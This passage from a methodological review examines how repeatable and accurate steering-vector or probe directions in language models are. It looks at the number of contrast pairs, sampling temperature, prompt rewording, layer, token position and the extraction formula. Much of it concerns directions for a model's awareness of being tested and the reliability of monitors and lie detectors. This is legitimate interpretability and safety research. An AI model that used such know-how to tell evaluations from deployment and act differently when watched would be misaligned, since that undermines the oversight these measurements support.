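Averaging can improve other measures of agreement at a different rate. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) calculates this improvement for comparisons of how models of different media, such as images and text, represent the same scenes. In that setting, the Spearman–Brown formula holds if the noise and the differences between scenes are spread across the same directions in the same proportions. If much of the noise lies in directions along which the scenes hardly differ, averaging improves agreement faster than the formula predicts. It is therefore safer to check a prediction made from a small set of prompt pairs against a larger set.

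### New contrast pairs

Braun tested how many pairs are needed to get a stable direction. The experiment used 36 datasets of two-option questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, and took activations at the answer from layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs, drew 25 random subsets of each size from 15 to 150 pairs, and measured the cosine similarity between each subset's direction and the reference. For most datasets, the similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, and used 250 in the other experiments.

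These figures are higher than two independent extractions would give, because Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs that made up the reference. The two directions therefore share some of their errors. With the notation above, the expected similarity between a subset of n pairs and the reference is

√[(S + E/500) / (S + E/n)]

Even with no signal at all, this equals √(n/500), which is 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150.

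The same expression can be used to estimate how well separate sets would have agreed. A dataset that just reaches 0.9 at 100 pairs has about 31 times as much noise as signal, so R₁ is about 0.03. Two separate sets of 100 pairs would then agree at about 0.76. For a dataset that just reaches 0.95 at 150 pairs, two separate sets of 150 would agree at about 0.86. These figures are lower partly because separate sets share no pairs, and partly because a second small sample is noisier than a 500-pair reference. In the first case, a reference from 500 different pairs would have given about 0.85 instead of 0.9. Braun's choice of 250 pairs still looks reasonable, because two separate sets of that size would agree at roughly 0.9 in both cases.

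Braun also found that directions settled faster for behaviours that were easier to steer. In those datasets, the differences from individual pairs agreed more closely with each other, which corresponds to a higher R₁.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* avoids the overlap by comparing separate halves of the material. Each pair contrasts a pleased message with an annoyed one on the same topic, and each topic has four pairs. All four stay in the same half, because sharing a topic between the halves would inflate their agreement. With 28 pairs in one half and 32 in the other, agreement at the last token across four models ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa, and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

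These results suggest that different directions need different numbers of pairs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two directions from the smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, would agree at 0.9 with about 47 pairs each in English, 114 in Hausa and 2,400 in Yoruba, if the number of topics grew in proportion. The Yoruba estimate is very rough because the halves agreed at only about 0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.30. Even if the agreement were 0.30, more than 600 pairs would be needed. A classifier trained on Yoruba activations from the same layer correctly identified the sentiment of 62.5% of new messages, where chance is 50%. The activations therefore contained information about sentiment, but 30 pairs were far too few to estimate a direction reliably.

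Repeating the extraction with a different kind of item is a harder test than repeating it with more items of the same kind. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* keeps one type of cue in the prompt and computes directions from different question sets. In Gemma-3 12B, the directions from two sets of exam questions and from the pooled questions had similarities of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other. A direction from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, aligned with none of them. However, the pooled direction probably shares data with the others, which could inflate their similarity, and the BBH direction came from a much earlier layer, which could explain its disagreement.

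### New responses and other temperatures

When the model writes the texts itself, as in the persona-vector pipeline, sampling the responses also adds randomness. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often.

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, repeated an entire extraction 30 times at each of several temperatures. They studied six occupational roles instead of personality traits, among them a cashier, an athlete, a lawyer specialising in mergers and acquisitions, and a professor of corporate law. The method is otherwise very similar:

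1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers 90 questions under a system prompt that assigns the role. Fifteen questions come from the role's own field and 75 from the fields of the other roles.
2. GPT-4.1-mini grades how well each answer expresses the role, from 0 to 3. Answers count only if they score at least 2 and are coherent, and those that score 3 get more weight.
3. For each question, the researchers subtract the activation under the model's default prompt from the activation under the role prompt.
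4. They average the differences separately for questions inside and outside the role's field, and then give the two averages equal weight.

All 30 runs used the same wording for the role prompt, the default prompt and the questions. The table gives the average similarity between two runs, from the least to the most consistent role. The last two columns give the lowest similarity for any role, first between averages of 15 runs each, then between the role's average direction and its average direction at temperature 0.

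| Model | Temperature | Two single runs | Two averages of 15 runs | Compared with temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.9998 | – |
| Qwen | 0.5 | 0.938–0.984 | 0.9957 | 0.976 |
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.915–0.977 | 0.9939 | 0.971 |
| Qwen | 1.5 | 0.898–0.964 | 0.9927 | 0.954 |
| Llama | 0 | 0.995–0.998 | 0.9997 | – |
| Llama | 0.5 | 0.930–0.969 | 0.9950 | 0.971 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 0.907–0.954 | 0.9932 | 0.950 |

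The rows for temperature 0 are not informative because the 30 runs are nearly identical without random sampling. At higher temperatures, pairs of runs had a similarity of about 0.90 to 0.98. Changing the temperature didn't change the average direction much.

The agreement of 0.993 or more between averages follows almost entirely from the agreement between single runs, so it adds little evidence. If two runs agree at 0.898, the formula predicts 0.9925 for averages of 15 runs, and the measured figure was 0.9927. A researcher who runs the pipeline only once should expect the lower, single-run agreement.

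Some of this stability comes from a component that all the roles share. Between 36% and 84% of each role direction's squared length lies along the average of the six role directions. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues removed this shared component, the similarity for the least consistent role at temperature 1 fell from 0.915 to 0.872 in Qwen and from 0.907 to 0.769 in Llama. Difference scores similarly lose some of their apparent reliability when common content is removed. Every run's remainder was still closest to the average for its own role.

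Changing the questions had a larger effect than sampling new answers. For the same role and run, the direction from questions inside the role's field had an average similarity of 0.77 to 0.79 with the direction from questions outside it. For different roles at temperature 1, the corresponding figures were 0.37 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, so the directions retained something specific to the role. The drop from above 0.9 to below 0.8 has at least two possible causes, and repeating the run 30 times with the same 90 questions does not reveal either. One of the directions came from only 15 questions, and a lawyer answering a legal question may really differ from a lawyer answering a question about sport.

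### Random seeds and the parts of a direction

Some researchers break a steering vector into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a limited set of patterns. These parts appear to be less repeatable than the steering vector itself.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for connections between such patterns in different layers and combines the patterns into steering vectors. Its robustness check, on Gemma-2-2B, draws the contrast examples twice with different random seeds. For sycophancy, the two runs shared only 58% of all the connections found in either run, but the resulting steering vectors had an average similarity of 0.97. For toxicity, the runs shared more connections (77%), but the vectors were less similar (0.90). *CircuitSteer* attributes the vectors' similarity to averaging, which makes the final vector insensitive to exactly which connections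 go into it. Both draws came from the same fixed pools, so overlap between the examples may have raised the agreement here too.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained sparse autoencoders on differences between individual activations and used language models to label the resulting parts. When they repeated the procedure with another seed, they found similar themes, but the number of parts and the boundaries between them changed. At one layer of Qwen, a direction for medical text had four parts with the first seed and six with the second, and only the second run had separate parts for treatment and for scientific research. A direction for unsafe text at the same layer went from seven parts to five.

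Hiramatsu and colleagues also scored how consistent a vector's effects were from prompt to prompt. For the whole difference of means, this score changed by at most 0.021 between seeds across eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. This is only indirect evidence that the vector was stable, because two different vectors can have similar scores. They don't regard their decomposition of the vector into components as unique. A claim that a sycophancy direction "contains" a particular component would therefore need its own replication, even if the whole direction is very repeatable.

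### Errors that every repeat shares

The averaging formula counts anything that stays the same across repeats as signal. Suppose μ is the sum of a trait component τ and an error b caused by the wording, such as a difference in tone between the two sets of instructions. Let τ and b be perpendicular, each with squared length 1, and let the noise from a single pair have squared length 18.

Without the wording error, two directions from 100 pairs each would have a similarity of 1/1.18, or 0.85, with each other and 0.92 with τ. With the error, their similarity with each other rises to 2/2.18, or 0.92, but their similarity with τ falls to 0.68. The error makes the measurement more repeatable but less accurate. Adding pairs would push the similarity between the two directions towards 1, but their similarity with τ would never exceed 0.71.

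*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* describes a sentiment direction that was highly repeatable but measured almost nothing except sentence length. The direction, extracted from Yoruba text in the model AfroLlama, had a split-half agreement of 0.943. Its absolute cosine similarity with a direction that separates long sentences from short ones was 0.997.

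The role study has errors of this kind as well. Qwen's default prompt includes a line about the model's identity, which the role prompt replaces. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues acknowledge that the role directions may partly encode the absence of this line, and all 30 runs share that flaw. Llama also named its own role in about 20% to 28% of the answers used for extraction, with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer". At temperature 0, repeated runs agreed at 0.995 or better. But when the researchers removed the answers that named the role, the lawyer's direction had a similarity of only 0.945 with the original. (Removing them also changed the mix of questions, so not all of the shift is due to the naming.)

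Researchers who use language models to grade texts or answer questionnaires face the same problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs on every scale of its questionnaire, but distinguishes this from retest reliability in people. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on grading language learners with AI, explains that agreement between runs with one prompt and one model generalises only to that prompt and that model. Even varying both would not expose every error. If longer answers get higher scores under every prompt and model, the analysis counts the effect of length as a real difference between learners, which raises the reliability coefficient.

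For trait directions, the obvious next step is to vary the wording. Noël found that averaging over framings made scores more reliable, while averaging over items did not. But a few rewordings may not be enough to measure how much the wording affects scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a grader that always gives the same response the same score under the same instructions, but whose scores change when the instructions are rephrased. Repeating the grading with one phrasing would show no error. With three phrasings and 210 responses, the estimated reliability averaged 0.865, but the middle 90% of simulated studies ranged from 0.667 to 0.988.

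## Does rewording the prompts give the same direction?

Rewording the prompts can greatly change a trait direction if the wording itself separates the trait examples from the no-trait examples. In Noël's study of awareness of being tested, directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from different items. Rewording matters much less when the new words appear on both sides of the contrast, because the subtraction cancels most of their effect.

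### Noël's 36 directions for one trait

Noël wrote twelve framings, each a short paragraph that comes before the task. Six explicitly describe an evaluation, such as a benchmark, a leaderboard, a certification or a trial that an oversight team is monitoring. The other six read as ordinary use, such as a private chat, a customer support conversation or an agent partway through a job.

The monitored trial framing includes the sentence "Supervisors are observing this session as it happens." The private chat framing describes the conversation as "not being recorded, graded, scored, ranked, or reviewed by anyone at all". The agent framing describes the user as waiting for the finished result and includes the sentence "There is no grader in this loop." A researcher could reasonably use either of the last two to describe ordinary use, and would have little reason to expect the choice to matter.

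Noël combined every evaluation framing with every ordinary one to make 36 pairs, wrapped each pair around identical task text, and computed a direction from it in ten open-weight models from four families. Directions from the same pair of framings but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. The figures were nearly the same in the smallest family, SmolLM2, at 0.9995 and 0.3818.

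Noël also divided the variation in direction by source. About 27.3% was common to all the framings, 39.9% depended on the evaluation framing and 31.5% depended on the ordinary framing. Only about 1.3% depended on the particular combination of framings, so each direction is close to the sum of a part that all 36 share, a part from its evaluation framing and a part from its ordinary framing.

The average of 0.37 probably overstates how well two independent researchers would agree, because some of the directions in it have a framing in common. If the three pieces are at right angles, the expected similarity is the sum of the shares that two directions have in common:

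| Framing in common | Number of comparisons | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framing | 90 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary framing | 90 | 0.59 |
| Neither | 450 | 0.27 |

The weighted average of these is 0.375, which matches the measured figure. The last row applies to two researchers who each write both sides of the contrast themselves. They should expect a similarity of about 0.27, or an angle of 74 degrees. That is low, but well above the near-zero similarity of random directions, so the framings do have something in common.

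### Is the difference just the framing's own words?

Noël averaged activations over all the tokens in the prompt, including those of the framing, so the directions might differ simply because the averages include different words.

To check this, Noël recomputed the directions from the last token alone. The framing comes before the task, so the prompt ends with the same text under every framing, and any difference in the last activation must come from what the model carried forward from the framing. The average similarity between different pairs of framings was 0.3520, slightly lower than before, and the similarity within a pair was 0.9835. Counting the framing's tokens therefore doesn't explain the disagreement between framings.

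### Items that vary in wording

Noël's items all repeat one pair of framings, so the near-perfect agreement between them doesn't show whether other wordings would give the same direction. The more varied contrast set that Archit Manek released is a better test. A single item from that set gives a poor estimate of the full set's direction. This may be partly because the two sides of each item have different answer letters, whose effect on the direction averages out only over many items.

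The 0.931 agreement between the halves of Manek's set is more useful evidence than Noël's 0.9995 because the halves contain different wordings. But both halves come from the same source, and someone else's set could differ from Manek's more than the halves differ from each other.

### Braun's seven prompt types

Braun tested a different kind of rewording on the 36 datasets of two-option questions. Each prompt used one or more of three elements, giving seven prompt types: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and the answer already filled in. For the corrigibility dataset, the instruction is to answer as someone "willing to accept changes to your core goals".

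Braun compared directions for the same behaviour derived from different types of prompt and found similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The three types that combined a filled-in answer with an instruction, examples or both had similarities of 0.61 to 0.86 with each other. The three types without a filled-in answer had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.44. The lowest similarities were between types with a filled-in answer and types without one. Braun points out that the activations in these comparisons come from different moments, one before the model has chosen an answer and the other after the answer has already appeared. The difference in wording therefore does not fully explain the 0.07.

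Adding an instruction made the directions much more repeatable. When the prompt had an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough to produce a direction with a similarity above 0.95 to the full-data direction in most datasets. One would expect this if every pair contains the same instruction. But adding an instruction did not make steering more reliable. Across the seven prompt types, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29% to 43% of test questions, and no type was consistently best.

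Steering with the seven directions tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. For many pairs of prompt types, steering success across datasets correlated above 0.8. Braun concludes that the prompt types give "alternative linear approximations" of the same behaviour, and that a behaviour's steerability depends mainly on how the model represents it.

The results for individual questions fit this conclusion less well, because the correlations were mixed, and the type with only worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. If the seven directions were the same direction plus some noise, they should mostly help and harm the same questions. The correlation across datasets could instead arise because some behaviours are easy to change in many different ways. Braun also used only one model and gave all the test questions in the format of one of the seven types, which may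 have favoured that type.

### Wording that both sides share

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found directions that barely changed with the prompt format. They generated matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as hardiness and helplessness, and gave them to the model Qwen3-8B in five formats. In one, the story stood alone, and in others it was a user's message or the model's own reply. Two formats also added a description that named both concepts. The average similarity between directions from different formats was 0.92 to 0.97. Directions from separate halves of the stories had a similarity of about 0.994, so the format had a real but small effect.

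This is compatible with Noël's result. Scherbakov and colleagues added the same words to both sides of the contrast, so those words mostly cancel and leave the difference between the stories. In Noël's prompts, the framing is the only difference between the two sides, so it doesn't cancel. Changing only the shared text therefore doesn't test whether the direction depends on the wording that creates the contrast.

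Scherbakov and colleagues also note that a concept can give different directions when paired with different opposites, so they treat the pair as defining the direction. In Noël's results, 31.5% of the variation depended on how the prompt described *not* being tested, which gives an idea of how large this effect can be.

### Were the framings unusually diverse?

Noël concedes that the 36 framings are a designed set and not a sample of what researchers write, so the size of the effect is specific to this design. The effect may partly reflect an unusually varied choice of framings. Noël replies to this objection that two earlier studies, each with its own wording, reported correlations between model size and test-awareness scores that fall inside the range the 36 framings produce. This reply is weak because the range runs from −0.99 to 0.94, so nearly any correlation would fall inside it. The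 comparison also concerns scores, so we can infer little from it about how much the directions in the earlier studies would have differed.

Evidence from other prompt sets is more useful here. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares directions from four kinds of cue in Gemma-3 12B. Three of the directions had similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, although they came from very different layers, and the fourth aligned with none of them. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) contrasts responses written as a character high in a trait with responses written as a character low in it. Directions for the same trait from different pairs of characters had a median similarity of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for different traits.

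Rewordings by a language model may vary less. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, used the persona-vector pipeline for 20 traits in three models. GPT-5 wrote five pairs of instructions for each trait, and they combined each pair with 100 questions. Of the variation among the 500 differences, 16% came from the instructions, 42% from the questions and 42% from particular combinations of the two. Reweighting the five instruction pairs left the final direction almost unchanged (similarity above 0.99), and Robertson and colleagues concluded that the effect of the instructions is too small to matter.

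The 16% is the instructions' share of the variance in individual differences, but researchers use the average difference. Averaging over 100 questions reduces the variance from the other two sources from 84 units to about 0.84, but leaves the 16 units from the instructions unchanged. About 95% of the remaining variance would then come from wording. Reweighting the five texts is also a mild test, because the average still uses the same five. Five new texts by another author might change the average more.

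Some concepts may also be less sensitive to wording than others. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into actions. It found that directions for the same concept from different templates were much more aligned than directions for different concepts. But its templates for "knife" all contain the word "knife", whereas descriptions of an evaluation don't have to share any particular word.

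The objection is partly right, because the amount of disagreement depends on how varied the wordings are. But whether Noël's set is too varied depends on the researcher's claim. A direction for "awareness of being tested" ought to cover benchmarks, certifications and monitored trials, because these are all tests. A researcher who tried only one of them could avoid the problem by making a narrower claim.

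### One trait or several?

A model may have a single direction for being tested, and each framing adds its own error to it. Or "being tested" may be our name for several things that the model represents separately, such as being watched, being graded and being compared with other models. The common 27% fits both explanations, since it could be the trait itself or whatever the separate things share.

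The two explanations predict different patterns of similarity. If the framings only add unrelated errors, their directions should all be about equally similar to each other. If different framings measure different things, the directions should form groups, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between groups.

The personality results roughly fit the first pattern. Suppose that each direction is a shared part plus an unrelated error, and that two of them have a similarity of 0.595. The similarity between one direction and the average of four others should then be

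0.595 / √(0.595 + 0.405/4) = 0.71

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* measured a median similarity of 0.747 and a mean of 0.691. This is only a rough check, because an average over hundreds of traits could hide groups within some traits.

In other results, the directions seem to fall into groups. When Robertson and colleagues extracted a direction for hallucinating (making up facts) in the model Gemma 2 2B, two of the five instruction pairs gave directions that disagreed with the other three at most layers. Leaving those two out improved steering. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, a different two disagreed, and leaving them out made steering slightly worse. An outlying wording can therefore contain useful information, so disagreement alone isn't a good reason to discard it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report that several ways of eliciting the same persona all steered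 a model, but brought out different aspects of it.

Both explanations can be true of the same model. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied simple relations such as "opposite of". They built vectors from the outputs of attention heads, which move information between tokens, instead of using a difference of means. The heads that most affected the model's answers gave nearly perpendicular vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A mostly separate set of heads gave vectors that grouped by relation across formats.

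The two kinds of vector had different effects on Llama 3.1 70B, even when both came from the same French examples of opposites. Adding the first kind made the model more likely to answer "salty" with French words, while adding the second made the English word "sweet" more likely. Opiełka and colleagues found that the second kind worked more consistently across formats but usually had a weaker effect. A shared representation can therefore exist even when directions from different prompts look almost unrelated, though it may not be what most affects the output.

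The published averages don't show whether rewording the prompts gives the same direction for awareness of being tested. A table of similarities between all 36 directions would help, because it would reveal any groups of similar directions that a shared framing doesn't explain.

### Averaging over framings

If the framings add unrelated errors, averaging directions from several framings makes the part they share stronger relative to the errors. Let ρ be the fraction of a direction's squared length that all framings have in common. The Spearman–Brown formula applies again, with pairs of framings in place of contrast pairs and ρ in place of R₁. It gives the expected similarity between two averages, each over k unrelated pairs of framings. Its square root is the similarity between one average and the shared direction. The table uses ρ = 0.27, from Noël's results.

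| Pairs of framings (k) | Similarity to the shared direction | Similarity between two averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

It would take about 25 pairs of framings before two averages agreed at 0.9.

An average of many directions can look more reliable than it is. Noël's 36 directions come from only six texts on each side, so averaging them reduces the framing-specific variation by a factor of 6, not 36. Two such averages from entirely new framings should have a similarity of about 0.70. If the 36 directions were independent, their average similarity of 0.37 would imply a similarity of about 0.96 between the two averages.

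Researchers can use more framings without adding prompts. Instead of 300 pairs of prompts made from one pair of framings and 300 items, they could use 30 pairs of framings with ten items each. In a design like Noël's, this would lose almost no precision, because a single item already gives nearly the same direction as the full set.

Averaging over framings can't remove an error that all of them share, just as adding contrast pairs can't remove an error in the wording. If the evaluation framings all had a more formal tone than the ordinary ones, and tone accounted for a third of the squared length of the shared part, the cosine similarity between the average direction and the trait couldn't exceed 0.82.

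When framings capture different concepts, averaging their directions also produces a mixture of those concepts. If half the framings give a direction for being watched and the other half give a perpendicular direction for being graded, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Writing more framings about grading would move the average towards grading. Adding framings in the same proportions would make the average more repeatable, but it would still be a mixture in proportions the researcher chose.

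## How much depends on the layer, the token position and the formula?

The layer, the token position and the formula can each change a result a lot. The layer or token position that works best on one set of texts may work badly on another, so researchers can't choose them once and reuse them everywhere. Among formulas, the difference of means usually does well compared with more elaborate alternatives, except when a few of the numbers in an activation vary far more than the rest.

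### Directions from different layers

In a model with 32 layers, the same contrast pairs give 32 directions, one per layer. Each layer transforms the activations it receives, so these directions are not repeated measurements of one quantity.

Suppose the next layer in the toy model from the first section rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The difference of means changes from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original. But the four replies still score 7.6, 8.0, 3.0 and 2.6, so the two directions give the same measurements.

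Layers add and remove information, but they also turn directions a great deal. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) follows difference-of-means directions through the layers where a model comes to separate a concept. The directions at the start and end of this stretch have an average similarity of only 0.285. The turning can also be uneven. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), preference directions from layers 29 to 59 have similarities of at least 0.5 with each other but are nearly perpendicular to those from layers 2 to 17. A direction from one of the later layers predicts preferences about as well when applied to another later layer's activations, but predictions get much worse between early and late layers.

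A low cosine similarity between directions from different layers is therefore not evidence that they are unreliable. A fairer test is to score the same texts at both layers, using each layer's own direction, and check whether the scores or rankings agree. Another is to compare steering effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found that its direction from layer 3, which aligned with none of the others, still changed the model's behaviour on a different set of questions.

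*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) recommends comparing two traits or two extraction methods over many layers by computing the cosine similarity of their directions at each layer and then averaging the similarities. The two directions rotate together from layer to layer, so averaging each one over the layers first would combine nearly perpendicular vectors and lose the relationship between the two directions. Layer numbers also need converting to relative depth when models have different numbers of layers, since layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B.

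### The best layer is hard to locate

Researchers often use the layer with the highest AUROC, and some treat its position as a finding. Manek, for example, reported that the peak layer for awareness of being tested shifts with model size. Noël resampled the test items to check how precisely the data locate this peak. The peak moved across 26% of the layers in the median case (about eight layers in a 32-layer model) and 83% in the worst case. The peak AUROC ranged only from 0.675 to 0.873.

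This happens because the curve is nearly flat at the top. If two layers have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.79, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02, the worse layer will have the higher estimate about 36% of the time. Noël concludes that the peak may well shift with model size, but that its position is too uncertain to show this. He suggests reporting how often each layer ranks first.

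A flat peak matters much less to someone who only needs a layer that works. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), each model's result is a partial correlation, and using any of the top three layers instead of the best one would change it by at most 0.015.

Researchers still have to find the right range of layers for each model and trait. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that the best layer for detecting true statements was 64% to 80% of the way through the model in seven sizes of Qwen2.5. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studied two small, older models and found that the best layer for detecting bias was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. The paper's explanation is that bias in its texts depends on particular words, and early layers have the most information about which words are present. In *Don't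 Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) extracted directions for four states, such as happy versus sad, in eight models. In the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, they selected layer 27 for wellbeing and layer 48 for interest. Layer 48 was the last one they searched, so a later layer might have been better.

Both papers that compared the last layer with the others found that it was never the best. But simple rules about layers still need testing. Noël recommended leaving out the first and last layers when looking for the peak, then tested this advice on new framings. Its estimated effect on the reliability of model comparisons ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the recommendation.

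### Choosing the layer on the test texts

If a researcher tries every layer on the test texts and reports the best AUROC, the result will be too high, because chance probably raised the best layer's score. Suppose a direction contains no information at any layer, and the test has 100 texts on each side. The AUROC at a single layer then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04. The best AUROC from ten independent layers would average 0.56, and the best from 30 would average 0.58.

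Neighbouring layers are similar, so the number of independent tries is usually smaller than the number of layers. Noël estimated this number at between 4 and 44.5 for the models in an earlier study of awareness of being tested. That study scored each model by the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5, in either direction, across its layers. For a typical model, picking the best layer would by itself produce about 30% of the reported score.

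Choosing a layer on the test data inflates its score by an amount that varies widely. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on separate validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output layer only because it had been chosen on the test data. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the average inflation for each task was only 0.001 to 0.019.

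Using separate texts removes this bias, but the layer that works best on them may not work well on the texts that matter. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested ten lie detectors on Llama 3.3 70B. For two of them, the standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5, where separation was weak or near chance on most evaluations. The main results therefore use layers 22 and 36, which had done better on a validation set of role-play texts. Moving one detector's direction from layer 5 to layer 36 raised its score on one evaluation from 0.505 to 0.956, but lowered it on another from 0.292 to 0.000.

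### Which tokens to read

A text of 200 tokens has 200 activations at each layer, but a trait score is a single number. Researchers usually use the activation at the last token, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens, or average the activations over the prompt or response. An average is less sensitive to any one token, but it can dilute a signal that is present at only a few tokens.

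Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a model for which the choice of layer determines whether the directions appear to work. They computed directions from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the directions could separate questions in an honesty benchmark from real user conversations. At the last token, the directions for five of the six models worked best somewhere in the early to middle layers or later. For the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and stayed near chance after that.

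When the scores were averaged over all the prompt's tokens, Nemotron's middle and later layers now separated the two kinds of text, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. This means the benchmark question scored as *less* test-like than the real conversation in about 70% of comparisons. Heidari and colleagues point out that the separation is real but its sign depends on the benchmark.

So a researcher could conclude that Nemotron represents being tested only in its first few layers, that it does so throughout its later layers, or that the direction is backwards. A score based only on distance from 0.5 would treat 0.3 and 0.7 as equally good. That may be acceptable for checking whether the activations contain any relevant information, but a monitor using a direction that scored 0.3 would do worse than guessing.

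The best way to combine tokens can also depend on the amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, using only the last token worked best with 100 labelled examples. With 10,000, learning a weight for each of the last several positions worked better, reducing the error measure by 0.025 to 0.046. Smaller details, such as whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, can matter too, but papers often don't report them.

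### When one number dominates the activation

The difference of means weights all coordinates (the numbers in an activation) equally, whatever their scale. This is a problem in Gemma 3, where a single coordinate accounts for a large share of the total variance. Martorell and Bianchi found that the plain difference of means failed over whole ranges of Gemma's layers. For example, the separation between happy and sad texts could vanish or change sign.

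Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to the trait. The second has a standard deviation of 1, and the trait raises it by 3. With 20 responses in each group, the averages of the first coordinate will typically differ by about 30 by chance, so the difference of means might be (30, 3). Scores along this direction are almost entirely noise, and the two groups are only 0.003 standard deviations apart. In a small test set, chance differences in the first coordinate could easily put the groups in the wrong order.

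Martorell and Bianchi's solution was to divide each coordinate of the difference by its variance within the two groups:

vⱼ = (mean⁺ⱼ − mean⁻ⱼ) / s²ⱼ

where j is the coordinate and s²ⱼ is its average within-group variance. In the example, this changes (30, 3) to (0.003, 3), and the groups are now almost 3 standard deviations apart. All 32 of their directions separated the test texts in the intended order after this step, though they had chosen the layers on those same texts and acknowledge that the amount of separation is optimistic.

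The result for Gemma was also poor in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), where the difference of means for sentiment had an AUROC of only 0.63. The paper's explanation is that most of the vector's length lies along directions that don't carry sentiment. A low AUROC from a raw difference of means is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent a trait.

### Four formulas on the same data

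Dividing by the variances deals with differences in scale, but not with noise that is correlated between coordinates. Linear discriminant analysis deals with both. Its direction is

v = Σ⁻¹(mean⁺ − mean⁻)

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within the groups. Braun notes that this gives the same direction as the difference of means if the noise has equal variance in every direction. Otherwise the two usually differ. Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best predict which group each example belongs to. Another option is the first principal component of the paired differences, the line along which they vary most.

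Suppose that the trait raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both have a within-group variance of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both also respond to the length of the text. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from text to text, a large sample gives these results:

| Formula | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component of the centred differences | (1, 1) | 0.65 |
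| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0.76 |
| Linear discriminant | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 |

The second coordinate contains no information about the trait by itself, but it shows how much of the first is due to length. The discriminant and logistic regression subtract 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first, which cancels much of the noise. The difference of means gives the second coordinate no weight because its average is the same for both sets of prompts. The principal component points along the correlated noise, which is the largest source of variation. The difference of means and the discriminant are 39 degrees apart, even though both come from the same data and neither has any sampling error. This doesn't show which of them would be better for steering.

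Another problem with the principal component is that standard routines first subtract the mean from the pair differences, which can turn the component away from the difference of means. In the first section's toy example, the pair differences were (5, 2) and (1, 6), with a mean of (3, 4). Subtracting the mean leaves (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so the first principal component is (1, −1), which is nearly perpendicular to the difference of means. Without this step, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.998. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, offers a version that avoids the problem by measuring both members of each pair from their midpoint. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the package flips it if the trait examples score lower on average than the contrasting ones.

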